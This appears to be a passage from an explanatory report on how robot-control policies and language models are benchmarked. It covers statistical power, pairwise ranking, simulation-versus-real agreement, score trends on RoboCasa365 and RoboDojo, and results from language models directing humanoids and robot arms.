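Ten attempts per task, a common number in robotics papers, can reveal only very large differences on that task. Pooling results across tasks makes smaller differences detectable. On RoboDojo's real robots, π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts and the next-best policy, InternVLA-A1, in 13. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time.

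Chen and colleagues repeated the whole real-robot test three times for these two policies and one other. Overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, so the gap is probably real. But they trained each policy only once per robot, so the repeats can't show how much the results would change with a new training run.

Ranking many policies takes more comparisons. Atreya and colleagues got a good ranking of seven policies from about 100. RoboColosseum, which ranked eight systems on several kinds of robot, needed about 1,100 comparisons to put 90% of pairs in the same order as its final ranking, and about 4,800 to reach 95%. These counts understate how many comparisons are needed, because the final ranking is based partly on the same data as each smaller sample.

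In a stricter check, Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for two of the robots, but on only 59% for a low-cost arm called SO-101, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing the pairs whose order is least certain cut the number of comparisons needed for 90% agreement to 400 to 500, from about 1,000 when the pairs were spread evenly.

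### One model on three benchmarks

The simulation success rates of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the model pretrained on handheld-gripper data, depend heavily on the benchmark. The table gives the rates reported in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 24 everyday kitchen tasks for one arm | 74.5% |
| RoboCasa365, all 50 test tasks | Kitchen tasks, many with several steps or movement around the room | 57.4% |
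| RoboCasa365, unseen combinations only | Multi-step tasks missing from the training data | 32.1% |
| RoboDojo, all 42 tasks | Two-armed tasks that test five different abilities | 13.9% |
| RoboDojo, open-ended instructions only | Goals missing from the training data | 3.6% |

RoboCasa, the predecessor of RoboCasa365, includes tasks such as moving an object, opening a door or making coffee. Its test uses unfamiliar objects but only five kitchens, two of which have styles that are not in the training data.

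In RoboCasa365, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 80% of attempts at single-skill tasks, 57% at multi-step tasks it had practised, and 32% at new combinations of skills. The last figure is much more relevant to a general-purpose robot, because nobody could record demonstrations of everything a household might want. The model's average score depends on the mix of these tasks and could be anywhere between 32% and 80%.

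RoboDojo is harder because it tests precision, memory and generalisation. In one task, the robot has to push tubes into narrow holes. In another, an object passes out of view on a conveyor belt, and the robot later has to pick out another of the same kind. Some tests of generalisation add as many as 25 irrelevant objects and change the lighting and background. Under those conditions, the average score of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the best policy in the original study, fell from 22 out of 100 to less than 2.

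Xiaomi's model did best on RoboDojo's long tasks, with 24% success, and succeeded in 19% of attempts at the precise ones. Its success rate on memory tasks was 7%, partly because Xiaomi gave the model no earlier images.

The tasks can be done, since expert operators controlling the simulated robots succeeded in 76% of attempts overall and 80% with open-ended instructions. These operators each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped create the training data, so an ordinary person might do worse.

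### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

RoboDojo tested ten policies both in simulation and on real robots, which allows a rough check of whether the two rankings agree. Among these ten, π0.5 came first in both. InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on real robots, while X-VLA fell from second to fifth. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

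Much of that agreement comes from two policies that accomplished almost nothing in either part. The correlation among the other eight is only 0.19. Simulation identified the strongest and weakest policies but was little help in ranking the rest.

Chen and colleagues deliberately used different tasks in simulation and on real robots, and two of the three real robots differed from the simulated one, so that result doesn't prove the simulator is inaccurate. Expert operators succeeded every time on the real tasks but failed a quarter of their simulated attempts, so the simulated tasks, or the controls for them, were harder for people too. A fair test of the simulator would require the same tasks and robots in both settings.

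Simulation can still help with training. Nasiriany and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 for four tasks in a real kitchen, with 20 attempts at each. Adding simulated demonstrations to the real ones raised average success from 62% to 80%.

Results from real-robot benchmarks also differ widely. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5 led RoboChallenge, a 30-task benchmark, with a success rate of 50.33%, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). On RoboDojo's real robots, the same model succeeded in one of 180 attempts.

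MolmoAct2 shows a similar contrast. It succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts in RoboDojo's simulation, but had the best estimated rating among specialised robot policies in all six RoboColosseum task categories. For two of RoboColosseum's robots, the policies had trained on data collected for MolmoAct2, and several researchers worked on both MolmoAct2 and RoboColosseum. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching, but familiar data may still have given MolmoAct2 an advantage.

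### What older tests did and did not foretell

Some older benchmarks are now so easy that the best models get similar scores. Meta-World has 50 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or using a drawer. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka rekabeti kızıştı* reports a top score of 91.9, with the next two models at 90 and 88.3. Good results on such short tasks were an early sign of the 80% success rate that Xiaomi's model later reached on RoboCasa365's single-skill tasks, but not of how badly policies would do when they had to combine skills or follow unfamiliar instructions.

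RoboCasa is more informative because four models have published scores on both it and its successor.

| Model | RoboCasa | RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.1% | 16.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 66.2% | 21.9% |
| RLDX-1 | 70.6% | 36.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 74.5% | 57.4% |

The four models rank in the same order on RoboCasa and RoboCasa365, but RoboCasa, the older benchmark, was a poor guide to how good each one was. The spread between them grew from 12 points on RoboCasa to 40 on RoboCasa365, and the weakest model lost nearly three quarters of its score.

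People can also overestimate how long robots will take to beat a test. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges called the "Humanoid Olympic Games", ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

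### Fitting a trend to the calendar

RoboCasa365 has the clearest record of recent improvement. Nasiriany and colleagues tested the first three models in the table, and Xiaomi reported results for the others in July 2026.

| Model | Average success | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 35.9% | 14.9% |
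| ABot-M0.6 | 46.6% | 7.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4% | 32.1% |

The average hides some uneven progress. ABot-M0.6 beat Qwen-RobotManip by 11 points overall but did only about half as well on unseen combinations. A trend fitted to the average would show progress towards general-purpose robots, even though ABot-M0.6 might be further from that goal.

The best published average success rate rose from 20.0% in March 2026 to 57.4% in July. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 99% in November 2026. But if the failure rate kept falling by the same percentage each month, success would not reach 99% until mid-2028. As with the sprint times, the forecast depends mostly on which formula is used.

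The scores are also hard to date. Diffusion Policy came out in 2023 and π0.5 in 2025, but nobody could test them on RoboCasa365 until the benchmark existed. The rise in scores spans three years by model release date but only a few months by test date. Neither date accounts for the effort developers put into training for this benchmark once it became popular.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable either. GR00T N1.5 scored 20.0% in the standard test but 51.1% after pretraining and further training on 500 demonstrations of each test task. *$\mu_0$* (2026) used only eight of the benchmark's tasks. By October, *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) was using Xiaomi's model to train a faster one, making the benchmark useful for improving speed as well as success.

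Convincing evidence of a trend over time would require several years of results on fixed tasks, with the same training data for everyone and some old policies retested each year. Epoch AI avoids averages by assessing the best robot for each task. This shows more clearly which jobs robots can do, but the best robot for laundry may be useless in a warehouse, so the results can't be combined to measure the ability of one general-purpose robot.

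### Language models controlling robots

Some recent gains have come from models not built mainly for robots. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, as Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models had five practice runs per task, with the option to save notes for later, and then made ten attempts per task in unfamiliar scenes.

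OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It did very well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking through a warehouse. If it completed all 40 attempts at these four tasks, it completed only 21 of the other 60.

Grasping was the main problem. None of the nine models got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever the robot put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. In a separate experiment with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

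Scores are still rising quickly between model versions. With partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 points out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2. A scaling law for robot demonstrations could not have predicted these gains, because it has no term for improvements in language models.

General-purpose models have also done well on real robot arms. Nguyen and colleagues ran 901 comparisons between three of these models and specialised policies, with neither trained for the task. The general-purpose models made more progress in 394 comparisons, less in 265 and tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by 12 and 11 percentage points, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. The three models were not included in the tests of specialised policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task, so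 the results don't show that they could replace a policy trained for a particular job.

GPT-6 Astra also briefly led RoboDojo. Understanding Robots looked at the individual tasks and found that the model excelled at those that required knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that required precise movements, and it might not have led if the benchmark had included a few more of them.

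Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In Anthropic's tests of programming a robot dog, Claude Opus 4.7 finished every task that at least one human team had completed, and was at least ten times faster.

Better control software can greatly improve a robot's performance without a better model. In an experiment by Robocurve, GPT-6.2 Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original software and in all ten with tools that let it adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still slow for this task, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.
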